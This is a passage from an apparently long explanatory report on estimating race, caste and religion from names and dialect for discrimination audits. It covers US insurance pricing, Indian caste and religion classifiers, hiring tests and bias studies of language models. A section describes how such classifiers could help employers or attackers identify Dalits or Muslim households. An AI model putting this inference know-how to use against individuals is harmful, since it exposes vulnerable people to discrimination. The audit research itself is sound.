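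As with the invented lender, these errors alone would make the gap look smaller. If each Black voter pays an extra amount G and everyone else pays the same price, the measured gap is the average extra payment among people labelled Black minus the average among people labelled White:

0.739 × G − 0.107 × G = 0.632 × G

The labels would therefore shrink the gap to about 63% of its true size. The true Black–White gap, based on self-reported race, was $2.655 a month, so the measured gap should have been about $1.68. Xin and colleagues calculated this effect more fully. They gave every voter the average premium for their self-reported group, then compared BIFSG's groups. This produced a gap of $1.712, slightly higher because it also included the premiums of Asian, Hispanic and other voters.

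With the actual zip-code premiums, however, the measured gap was $3.421, which is 29% larger than the true gap and twice what the mixing of groups would produce.

The difference arises because BIFSG's errors and insurance premiums both vary by neighbourhood, much as in the earlier example of a credit model that used postcode. BIFSG tends to mislabel Black voters in mostly White zip codes, where premiums are lower, and White voters in mostly Black zip codes, where premiums are higher. The labelled groups therefore differ more in where they live, and so in what they pay, than the real groups do.

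The zip-code data show this pattern. Across the 100 zip codes, BIFSG overcounted White voters by an average of 698. For every 1,000 White voters above the number that the statewide share would predict, the overcount rose by another 177. For Black voters, the average was an undercount of 541, but the estimated number rose relative to the true one by 224 for every 1,000 Black voters above the predicted number. (The paper's written definition of the error has the opposite sign, but the averages in its results match the voter counts only when a positive number means an overcount.)

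The remaining errors were still related to premiums after Xin and colleagues controlled for each zip code's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment. Adding similar controls to the price comparison did not remove the exaggeration either. The table shows the price gap relative to White voters in dollars a month.

| Group and controls | Self-reported race | BIFSG label |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no controls | 2.655 | 3.421 |
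| Black, age and gender | 2.550 | 3.263 |
| Black, age, gender and neighbourhood conditions | 1.736 | 2.272 |
| Hispanic, no controls | 3.546 | 3.323 |
| Hispanic, age, gender and neighbourhood conditions | 1.081 | 1.137 |

The controls reduced both versions of the Black–White gap, but the BIFSG version remained about 30% too large. The errors for Hispanic voters were much smaller, probably because their labels depend more on surname than on neighbourhood.

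The result is strong evidence that hard assignment can exaggerate a gap even when the labels look accurate, but the 29% figure would not apply to an insurer's own customers. Prices in this dataset follow neighbourhoods unusually closely because every driver has the same car, credit and driving record. Real premiums also vary between neighbours, and that variation may be related to race in other ways.

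For the same reason, weighting by the probabilities should have worked well here. Among people who share names and a place, race could affect these premiums only through age and gender. With calibrated probabilities, the weighted gap would probably have been close to $2.655. Xin and colleagues tested only hard assignment, so their results give reason for caution about hard assignment with BIFSG, but not about every use of its probabilities.

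### What Colorado and New York ask of insurers

The question matters in practice because some US states want insurers to check their own models for racial discrimination. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or models based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected groups, and makes insurers responsible for testing their systems.

In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator published a draft rule that set out a test for life insurers. Each year, an insurer would estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and use regression to compare approvals and premiums between groups. The comparison would control for policy type, policy size, age, gender and tobacco use. If a gap was statistically significant and above a set size, the insurer would have to find out which data had contributed to it. Given the North Carolina results, such a threshold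 could flag an insurer whose true gap was below the limit or clear one whose true gap was above it.

Insurers objected to the detailed requirements. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) also warned that BIFSG would introduce a significant error rate. In June 2024 a life insurers' trade group proposed a version that allowed other methods of estimating race and more choice over the controls. The proposed version would also have compared only people whom the insurer's model had scored similarly. This comparison would show whether an insurer treated people differently after the model had scored them, but could miss a racial gap in the scores.

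Colorado has since extended its broader rules to car and health insurers without settling on a test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use external consumer data to have policies and controls to determine whether their models may discriminate by race. Insurers must also correct any unfair discrimination found in the testing the regulator requires. The rules took effect for car insurers on 15 October 2025, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

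The testing requirements do not yet exist. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the regulator reissued a bulletin in June 2026 that excuses life, car and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports. The exemption lasts until the regulator adopts a testing rule for their type of insurance. Insurers must still follow the rest of the regulation, so a Colorado car insurer needs a system for detecting racial discrimination but has no official method for measuring it.

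New York's approach is less prescriptive. In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, its financial regulator encourages insurers to assess whether their underwriting or pricing has disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups. The regulator does not expect them to collect more data on race. They may use data they already have or infer group membership with "accepted statistical methodologies", which could include BIFSG but need not. Insurers also choose their own statistical test, so two companies with identical customers and prices could report different racial gaps if one used weighting and the other hard assignment.

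## Caste and religion inferred from Indian names

BISG and BIFSG depend on a government table of how many people with each surname belong to each racial group. India has no such table for caste or religion, so researchers have built substitutes from household surveys, exam records and court files. The resulting labels are much more accurate for religion than for caste.

Caste is an inherited social rank. In everyday life it means a person's jati, a hereditary community whose members mostly marry one another and often share an occupation, a diet and naming customs. The government sorts jatis into a few broad categories. Scheduled Castes (SC) are the groups that others historically treated as "untouchable", and many of their members call themselves Dalits. Scheduled Tribes (ST) are indigenous communities. Other Backward Classes (OBC) are a large, varied set of other disadvantaged groups. The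 state reserves college places and public jobs for all three. Most upper-caste people belong to the remaining category, "General".

### Why the American method does not carry over

An Indian surname can indicate caste, religion and region at once because each community has its own naming customs and usually one main religion and one home region. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indians. It lists names as revealing proxies for caste, religion, gender and ethnicity, with Banerjee and Khan as examples. Many Indians would take a Banerjee for a Bengali Brahmin, a member of the highest-ranking group of Hindu castes, and a Khan for a Muslim. Sarkar, another common Bengali surname, reveals much less because it began as a title, and both Muslims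 and Hindus of several castes have it.

An analyst building a surname table for India would first need a list of caste groups, but Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) note in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* that there are thousands of caste identities and that no authoritative source has codified them. The nearest thing to a surname table comes from the Socio-Economic and Caste Census, a government household survey that began in 2011. The government has not officially released the caste data, but researchers have used copies that circulate with earlier studies. A free program called Outkast uses about 140 million of these names, from 19 states, to estimate how likely a person with a given surname is to belong to a Scheduled Caste, a Scheduled Tribe or neither. It does not separate Other Backward Classes from upper castes.

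Addresses, the second part of BISG, are also less useful in India. The national census publishes figures on religion only for sub-districts and larger areas. Sambasivan and colleagues add that many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, so it is harder to infer a resident's characteristics from a postcode than in more segregated countries.

Finding the surname can be difficult too. *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues, 2022) explains that the customary order of names differs between states, so Jolly Abraham in one state might be Abraham Jolly in another. Some people put their ancestors' names first, as in Avul Pakir Jainulabdeen Abdul Kalam, a former president of India whose own first name was Abdul. A woman's name may include her father's. A program that treats the last word as the surname will often look up the wrong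 name.

### Caste-neutral surnames

After independence, many Indians adopted caste-neutral names to escape discrimination, according to *Caste Aside?* (Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of court records from the state of Bihar. Many people in Bihar now use a neutral surname such as Kumar at school, at work and on official papers, and keep a traditional one for private life or for access to certain state schemes. This practice is particularly common in vulnerable communities.

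The use of caste-neutral names appears to be fairly recent. Among more than 100,000 names in British Indian Army records from 1912, researchers found only 65 instances of neutral names such as Kumar and Sinha. Between 2009 and 2019, about half the people who brought cases to the Patna High Court, Bihar's highest court, had a caste-neutral name.

People with caste-neutral surnames such as Kumar are not a random sample of their castes. Kumar is the surname of 19% of Bihar's senior government employees but 7% of its registered farmers, and neutral surnames are most common in and around Patna, the state's largest city. Dalits whose surnames identify them as Dalit are therefore probably more likely to live in rural areas, and less likely to have government jobs, than other Dalits.

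Caste-neutral surnames can distort a measured gap between castes. Suppose that 1,000 Dalits apply to a bank for loans, and 400 of them, mostly with city jobs, have such surnames. The bank approves 70% of those 400 and 50% of the other 600, or 58% overall. An analyst who relies on surnames can identify only the 600 as Dalit and reports an approval rate of 50%. If the bank approves 75% of upper-caste applicants, the measured gap is 25 percentage points, although the true gap is 17.

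### Religion

Religion is easier to infer than caste because Muslim names in South Asia derive mostly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and Hindu names from Sanskrit and the Dravidian languages. F, Q and Z are more common in Muslim names than in Hindu ones because Sanskrit lacks those sounds, while P and V are rare in Muslim names because classical Arabic lacks them.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, built classifiers that infer religion from names. Their data came from a 2006 survey that gave names and self-reported religion for 115,180 rural households in 17 states. The best classifier learns which short runs of letters are typical of each religion, so it can also label names that were not in its training data. An earlier program, which looked up each part of a name in a reference list, could classify fewer than 60% of the names.

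The table shows the classifier's results on households the researchers set aside for testing. The classifier used the respondent's name and the name of a parent or spouse.

| Religion | Households in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 14,540 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Muslim | 1,570 | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Sikh | 551 | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| Christian | 421 | 89.0% | 69.1% |
| Buddhist | 73 | 92.9% | 71.2% |
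| Jain | 52 | 78.1% | 48.1% |

These figures imply that 99.6% of the people the classifier labelled non-Muslim were non-Muslim. If its errors are unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap between Muslims and non-Muslims will be only about 4% too small. The same kind of error halved the measured gap for the hypothetical US lender with surname and postcode labels.

The classifier was much less reliable for the smaller religions. It missed three in ten Christians, probably because Indians who convert to Christianity often keep their original names. It also missed more than half the Jains, whose names share linguistic roots with Hindu names. An audit using these labels could compare Muslims with Hindus, but it would leave out many Christians and Jains.

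Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi prepared a second test set of 20,000 household heads in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. They had no self-reported religion for these people, so each researcher independently labelled it from the names. They agreed on 99.91% of the labels, which is good evidence that informed readers interpret the names in the same way. However, the labels reflect perceived religion, and the household heads might have described themselves differently.

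### Caste from exam records

Vahini and colleagues tried to infer caste from full names, so they did not have to locate the surname. Their labels came from records of the All India Engineering Entrance Examination, which give each student's caste category. The most accurate model classified 73.05% of names correctly, and adding the student's state raised the best result to 74.70%. The same kinds of model reached 97% accuracy on gender.

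The caste result is weaker than it looks because the models predicted only two classes, General and Reserved, and Reserved combines SC, ST and OBC students. The models therefore could not distinguish a Dalit from a Yadav, a member of an OBC community that has acquired land and considerable political power in Bihar.

The test also counted each distinct name once and gave it the category that most of its holders had. If 60 General and 40 Reserved students share a name, the label "General" counts as one correct answer, even though it is wrong for 40 students. Accuracy per person could therefore be lower than accuracy per name.

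The researchers then applied a model to about 4 million usernames on Koo, an Indian social network. They multiplied each user's follower count by their number of posts and summed the products for each class. The total for General users was 10.47 times the total for Reserved users.

That ratio is hard to interpret. The model correctly labelled 72% of the exam names. If it had mislabelled 28% of each class on Koo, regardless of how many followers people had, the measured ratio could not have exceeded 72 to 28, or about 2.6. Its errors on Koo must therefore have been rarer or very uneven. A few accounts with huge followings may also dominate the totals, which would make the ratio depend on how the model labelled those few people.

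### A separate group for neutral names

Bhupatiraju and colleagues wanted to know whether a person's name was related to what happened to them in court. They collected 1,071,068 judgments by the Patna High Court from 2009 to 2019. The records gave the names of petitioners, respondents, lawyers and judges, but not their caste or religion.

To identify religion, the team trained a classifier on surnames from cases under the Hindu Marriage Act and a law on Muslim women's rights after divorce, since the people in those cases were presumably Hindu and Muslim respectively. For caste, they used the surnames and reported castes of 22.4 million Bihar households in the caste census. They randomly assigned each surname's holders to SC, ST or "Other" in proportion to that surname's shares in the census. For example, everyone named Trivedi went into "Other", while people named Kumar were split between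 "Other" (about 88%) and SC (about 12%).

This method was right for 87% of the held-out households, but labelling everyone "Other" would be right almost four times in five, because SC and ST people make up about 21% of Bihar's population. Random assignment can also give roughly the right totals without identifying individuals. A Kumar labelled SC is no more likely to be SC than a Kumar labelled "Other". A comparison based on these labels would have the same fault as weighting, which greatly understated the gap in party registration among North Carolina's voters.

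The researchers therefore put neutral names in a separate group for their main analysis. They counted a name as neutral if at least 15% of its holders reported a different caste category from the rest. The final list has 16 names, including Kumar, Singh, Sinha, Prasad, Mishra and Devi. Kumar falls slightly short of 15% on the published shares, so the list must depend partly on the team's qualitative research. As a check, the researchers asked a dozen elderly women in Patna what various surnames suggested to them. The women recognised Muslim names, some upper-caste names and Yadav at once, and nearly all said that certain Hindu names gave no clear sign of caste.

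Placing neutral names such as Kumar in a separate group revealed two patterns that sorting them into Scheduled Caste (SC) or "Other" would have obscured. Petitioners with neutral names were about 3 percentage points more likely than those with higher-caste names to choose a lawyer with a neutral or SC name. This difference came entirely from their choice of lawyers with neutral names, and petitioners with SC names showed no similar preference. When the petitioner and the judge both had neutral or SC names, the court was 1.1 points more likely to dismiss the case and 0.7 points less likely to decide it in the petitioner's favour. These small disadvantages were concentrated among petitioners with neutral names.

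It is unclear which castes face this disadvantage. The neutral group mixes Dalits, OBCs and upper castes, although the study often combines it with SC names and calls both "low-status". About a quarter of the petitioners in the neutral group are named Singh. According to the study, several upper castes use that name and SC people rarely do. The group "Other" similarly combines OBCs with Brahmins. The analysis controlled for district, year and type of case, but people with neutral names may also differ from others in income or education.

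### Job applications with revealing surnames

Researchers can avoid many of these problems with a matched-pair test, in which they send employers applications that differ only in the signal of identity and compare the responses. Because they invent the applicants, they do not have to guess anyone's caste and only need to choose names that employers will read as intended.

In the best-known Indian example, *The Legacy of Social Exclusion* (2007), Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell answered English-language newspaper advertisements for private-sector jobs. They applied as equally qualified men whose names suggested an upper-caste Hindu, a Dalit or a Muslim. Johnson (2007), in *Discrimination rife in Indian economy*, reports that only 450 of the 4,808 applications led to an invitation to an interview or a written test.

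The experiment's most quoted result is that Dalit applicants did two-thirds as well as upper-caste ones. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (2026) presents this as a ratio of callback rates, but the original figure of 0.67 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a callback divided by the chance of none). A 2009 version of the research, *Urban Labour Market Discrimination* by Thorat, Attewell and Rizvi, also reports odds, which were about two-thirds as high for Dalits and one-third as high for Muslims as for upper-caste Hindus.

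The odds ratio is close to the ratio of callback rates here because callbacks were rare. If 13% of upper-caste applicants received one, odds two-thirds as high would mean a rate of about 9% for Dalits, or 70% of the upper-caste rate. If half of upper-caste applicants had received one, the same odds ratio would mean a rate of 40% for Dalits, or 80% of the upper-caste rate.

Other experiments suggest that the penalty varies by industry. *Labor market discrimination in Delhi*, a test with 3,160 fictitious résumés and randomly assigned surnames, found no evidence of caste discrimination for software jobs. But for call-centre jobs, employers called back upper-caste applicants much more often than OBC applicants, and the gap was smaller for SC applicants. Siddique (2008), in *Caste Based Discrimination*, found that low-caste applicants had to send 20% more résumés to get the same number of callbacks,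 and that the gap was larger when the recruiter was male or Hindu.

All these results concern applicants whose names reveal their caste. A Dalit with a name that does not, such as Kumar, might avoid the penalty at this stage, which is one reason to take such a name.

### Caste bias in language models

Researchers use the same approach to test AI systems, but many name the caste outright. Bhatt and colleagues took sentences from Indian news and magazines and swapped one identity term for another, such as "Brahmin" for "Dalit". A widely used program that rates text as positive or negative gave lower scores to sentences with "Dalit" or "OBC". Among religions, it scored "Muslim" and "Hindu" lower and "Jain" and "Christian" higher.

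The same study used personal names only to test for gender bias. In that test, MuRIL, a language model trained on more Indian text, appeared less biased than a general multilingual model when the names were American, but more biased when they were Indian names such as Rahul and Pooja.

Bhatt and colleagues also tested 22 features of Indian English, such as "only" at the end of a sentence for emphasis. These features changed the sentiment scores, but in no consistent direction. The test compared Indian English with Western English, and no resource linked features of speech to groups within India, so the results provide no evidence about caste.

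Later tests that name castes cover far more groups. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on 85 identities, including 24 castes and 19 tribes. In one task, a model reads two versions of a scenario, such as a man caught stealing from a tourist, that differ only in the identity named, and chooses the more plausible one. The models consistently associated marginalised groups such as Dalits with negative scenarios more than with positive ones.

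*Sima AIunty* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told models to judge possible marriage matches from the viewpoint of someone from a traditional family of a stated caste. That instruction could explain a preference for the same caste, but differences between castes persisted when the researchers told the models to ignore caste and not to adopt biased views.

Real résumés rarely state a caste, so a test with surnames is closer to how an employer would use a model. In *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, Zaveri and Shah (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sets of 12 engineering résumés, four with SC surnames, four with ST surnames and four with surnames from all other groups, and asked each model to shortlist three. Without caste bias, each group would receive about a third of the places. Over 1,000 rounds, GPT-3.5 gave 84% of places to the other surnames, and GPT-4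 gave them 64%. When the prompt included three examples of earlier hires, one from each group, the figures fell to 43% and 37%. Both models are several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

Zaveri and Shah also asked the models to invent names for workers in 128 groups of occupations. SC surnames did not exceed 4% in any of nine broad divisions of work, although SC people make up 17.9% of India's workforce. The researchers used Outkast to assign each surname to its most likely category, and this hard assignment probably accounts for part of the shortfall. The résumé test avoids this problem because the researchers chose the surnames themselves.

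One study treated the surname Mishra as a clear sign of a dominant caste, whereas the Patna study listed it as neutral. Both used data from the same caste census, which suggests that these lists depend heavily on the researchers' categories and judgement.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined the castes represented in stories written by GPT-4. In stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the General category's share was 57 percentage points above its share of the population, and in Tamil Nadu it was 23 points above. Prompts that asked for more diversity removed the excess in some states, but in others they overcorrected or left OBC groups underrepresented.

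*ImplicitBBQ* directly compares named castes with indirect cues. The model reads about two people and must say, for example, which of them did something, when the text does not give enough information to decide. A score of zero means the model does not favour the stereotyped answer. With indirect cues, the average caste score for open-weight models was 0.60, the highest for any characteristic in the test. When the caste was named, the highest scores were lower, such as 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.23 and 0.15 with indirect cues. When the text did contain the answer, scores were much closer to zero.

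A likely explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful with words such as "Dalit" but not with subtler signs of caste. If so, a model that does well when the caste is named could still discriminate when it screens résumés.

### Tools that could also help people discriminate

A program that infers caste or religion for an audit could also help an employer reject Dalits or help attackers find Muslim households. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi thought some survey respondents might have misreported their religion for fear of persecution. Such a program could also remove the protection of a neutral surname. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's religion classifier became more accurate when it also used a parent's or spouse's name, and a similar caste classifier could reveal the caste of a woman named Kumari whose father had kept a traditional surname.

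Researchers who build these tools can reply that people who discriminate already know how to read names, and that auditors lack data on caste and religion. Thorat and colleagues note that Indian companies do not have to report the caste or religion of their staff. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi point to public lists of welfare recipients, which name millions of households but omit religion. With inferred labels, an auditor could check whether benefits reach Muslims and Hindus equally. The Sachar report of 2006 had already used names sorted by hand to document the disadvantages Muslims faced in getting credit.

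This is a good answer for an employer reading one application, who needs no software to recognise a Muslim or Dalit name, but it is less convincing for a list of every household in a state. The older religion program handled 0.4 names a second and would need about two years to process 25 million names. The newer classifiers can process at least 50,000 a second and would finish in under ten minutes. Researchers have already used one to label more than 25 million rural households in Uttar Pradesh.

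Some Indian institutions have tried hiding names instead. An essay in The India Forum reports that a government-commissioned study in 2021 recommended concealing surnames from the panels that interview civil service candidates, and that Bihar's recruitment commission adopted similar measures. The essay argues that hiring software can still infer caste from addresses, schools and fathers' occupations. It cites no test of an Indian hiring system, but the mechanism is plausible, since a US credit model can sort applicants by race through their postcodes. If employers remove surnames from the files altogether, auditors also lose the main signal they could use to detect the problem.

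Auditors can reduce the risk by publishing group totals and keeping individual labels private. Tests with invented applicants avoid it almost entirely because they label no real person. These tests can show how an employer or a model responds to a name, but finding out which groups received loans or welfare payments still requires labels for real people.

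## African American English as a stand-in for race

Names are of little help with anonymous social media posts, so researchers who study how software treats Black writers have often used dialect instead. They usually look for African American English (AAE, also called AAVE or AAL), a variety that many Black Americans speak. AAE has its own grammar, and several of its rules appear in writing.

| Feature | AAE | Standard American English |
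|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | He be working | He is usually working |
| No form of "to be" | He working | He is working |
| Completive "done" | She done finished | She has already finished |
| Negative concord | I ain't doing no dishes | I'm not doing any dishes |

African American English (AAE) has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be working" describes a habit and "he working" describes the present moment, so a speaker who confuses them has made a mistake in AAE. But the dialect is an imperfect stand-in for race. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor note in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all its speakers are African American. Most later research builds on their program for detecting the dialect.

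### A detector built from tweet locations

Blodgett and colleagues wanted a large collection of AAE tweets but did not know which Twitter users spoke AAE, so they used location instead. They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013 and kept those with coordinates inside US census block groups, the small areas that BISG also uses. They removed retweets, tweets with links and tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers to concentrate on casual conversation. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they averaged the racial make-up of the places the tweets came from. Someone who tweeted equally often from a 90% Black area and a 50% Black area would have an average of 70% Black.

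A statistical model then learned four vocabularies, one each for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian areas. It does this by going through the tweets many times and assigning each word to one of the four. Leaving out small smoothing terms, the chance that a word goes to vocabulary k is proportional to:

(the word's share of vocabulary k) × (n_k + 10 × d_k) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them are currently in vocabulary k, and d_k is group k's share of the user's average neighbourhood. If a user tweets from areas that are 20% Black and none of the other nine words in a tweet is currently in the Black vocabulary, the second factor is (0 + 2) / 19, or 10.5%. A word equally common in all four vocabularies therefore has a 10.5% chance of being assigned to the Black one. But a distinctive word can override the starting point set by location. "Iont",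 a spelling of "I don't", was 931 times as common in the Black vocabulary as in the others, which raises its chance to about 99%.

Once trained, the detector uses only the words of a new tweet. Its score is the estimated share of those words that come from the vocabulary of Black neighbourhoods. A score of 0.8 does not mean the tweet's author has an 80% chance of being Black. The detector also ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish the "be" in "he be working" from the "be" in "he will be working".

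Blodgett and colleagues checked the detector against known features of AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the Black vocabulary as in the others, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. Users with high scores for Black-aligned language used habitual "be" 12 times as often as users with high scores for White-aligned language, and completive "done" 9 times as often. This is good evidence that the score tracks AAE across large numbers of tweets. But these constructions were most common in tweets with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 and became rarer above that, perhaps because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter. Researchers who keep only tweets above 0.8 or 0.9, as several later teams did, may therefore select for distinctive vocabulary more than for AAE grammar.

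The team also found that standard language-processing software worked less well on AAE. A popular language identification program classified 13.2% of tweets by high-scoring users as non-English, compared with 7.6% of White-aligned tweets. The researchers read 300 tweets that either this program or Twitter's own identifier had classified as non-English, and only three were clearly in another language. An analyst who discarded "non-English" tweets before measuring public opinion would lose AAE speakers' views more often.

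### Bias in hate-speech datasets

In 2019 two teams used the detector to examine the data behind hate-speech classifiers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) began with two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. In the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the correlation between a tweet's AAE score and the label "offensive" was 0.42. In the larger, of about 100,000, the correlation with "abusive" was about 0.35. Correlations with the most serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in the smaller collection and 0.14 for "hateful" in the larger.

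They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had set aside. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of White-aligned tweets as offensive. The second wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of White-aligned tweets as abusive. Yet the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%. A likely reason is that annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets in that collection offensive, so the classifier was usually right to predict that label. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE.

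Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections, including the same two. They applied the classifiers to 1.1 million tweets by users with mostly Black-aligned language and 14.5 million by users with mostly White-aligned language.

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
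|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection used by Sap and colleagues | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Same | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Larger collection used by Sap and colleagues | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Same | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Tweets labelled by researchers for harassment | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Tweets labelled by researchers for racism and sexism | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
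| Same | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Tweets labelled by activists for racism and sexism | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |

The gap appeared whether crowdworkers, researchers or activists had supplied the labels. The one clear exception was a racism label that the classifier rarely assigned.

Sap and colleagues traced part of the problem to the annotators by asking crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets 42.5% of the time. The rate fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they encouraged workers to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same in each condition, so the original labels partly reflect what annotators did not know or consider. Some workers may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

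Toxicity labels also vary with annotators' attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap's team in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. False-positive rates calculated against such annotators' labels probably understate how often a classifier flags harmless AAE.

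### From dialect to race

The 2019 results concern tweets with certain words, but both teams drew conclusions about Black users. Sap and colleagues tested this inference on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, including 374 Black and 3,184 White users. The table shows the average probability that the classifier trained on the smaller collection assigned to the label "offensive".

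| How the researchers grouped the tweets | Black or AAE | White or White-aligned | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE score | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| Author's self-reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The racial gap is about a third the size of the dialect gap, but the paper's abstract gives a single figure, "up to two times", for both. Later papers have repeated that figure for self-identified Black authors as well.

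The difference is about what one would expect if the classifier responds only to dialect. In that case:

racial gap = dialect gap × (share of Black users' tweets in AAE − share of White users' tweets in AAE)

The two gaps in the table would fit this formula if the share of tweets in AAE were 32 percentage points higher for Black users, for example 35% against 3%. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons used different tweets and the first left out those with middling scores, but it is consistent with the weak correlation of 0.21 between the AAE score and being Black in the survey data. Many Black users write standard English online, or switch between the two varieties depending on their audience.

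The proxy makes the gap look about three times as large because the classifier and the detector respond to many of the same words. The hypothetical lender had a similar problem, since its credit model and race estimates both depended on postcode.

Later researchers have sometimes treated the detector's output as a fact about who wrote the text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes the 2016 collection as tweets by native AAE speakers, but Blodgett and colleagues never established who wrote the tweets, and they called their neighbourhood averages a rough proxy.

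### Swearing and topic

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that a single swear word could raise both a tweet's AAE score and its chance of an abuse label. The form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many Black Americans use casually, appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

To reduce this effect, they compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word in that form, the classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of White-aligned tweets as hate speech. But among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on the larger collection labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of White-aligned tweets as hate speech.

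In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) took about 6,000 tweets that contained swear words and had African American English (AAE) scores of at least 0.9, and replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning. The share that their classifiers marked as hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. They also compared tweets with different kinds of AAE grammar and found that grammar made little difference.

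Topic can have the same effect as swearing. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the larger collection by subject and found that some topics had both high AAE scores and many abuse labels. If Black users discuss a subject more often and annotators dislike that subject, the classifier may flag their tweets whatever dialect they use. However, controlling for content does not remove the whole difference. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews, and found that most of them were biased against AAE expressions in most settings after controlling for grammar, word type and meaning.

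Whether swearing is a confounder depends on the question. If casual swearing is normal among the people who write these tweets, a filter that removes their posts for swearing still harms them. The cause matters to a developer, who could try to teach the classifier how people use such words. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which four moderation systems handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but misclassified most friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. This suggests that the main difficulty is words whose meaning depends on who is speaking, because a classifier cannot judge that meaning from the text alone.

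### The same message in two dialects

Matched-pair tests, like those with Indian surnames, avoid the question of who wrote a text. Researchers compare a system's responses to the same message in AAE and in standard English. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Google's toxicity-rating tool Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and an AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95%. The added word is part of a common AAE construction and is not an insult here.

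Hofmann and colleagues brought this approach to language models in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They adapted the "matched guise" technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers' character. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), Hofmann's team gave a model a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] is" and compared how likely it was to continue with various adjectives. They used AAE tweets that crowdworkers had translated into standard English, and also ran a version with unmatched tweets to reflect real differences in what people write about.

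The models were more likely to associate the AAE versions with traits such as "dirty" and "lazy". When the prompt mentioned race explicitly, the same models described African Americans more favourably. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This training had apparently made the models careful about race without changing how they responded to dialect. The *ImplicitBBQ* results for caste show a similar contrast between named groups and indirect cues.

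### Opposite results for names and dialect

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested names and dialect separately on the same 19 models. The models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may respond differently.

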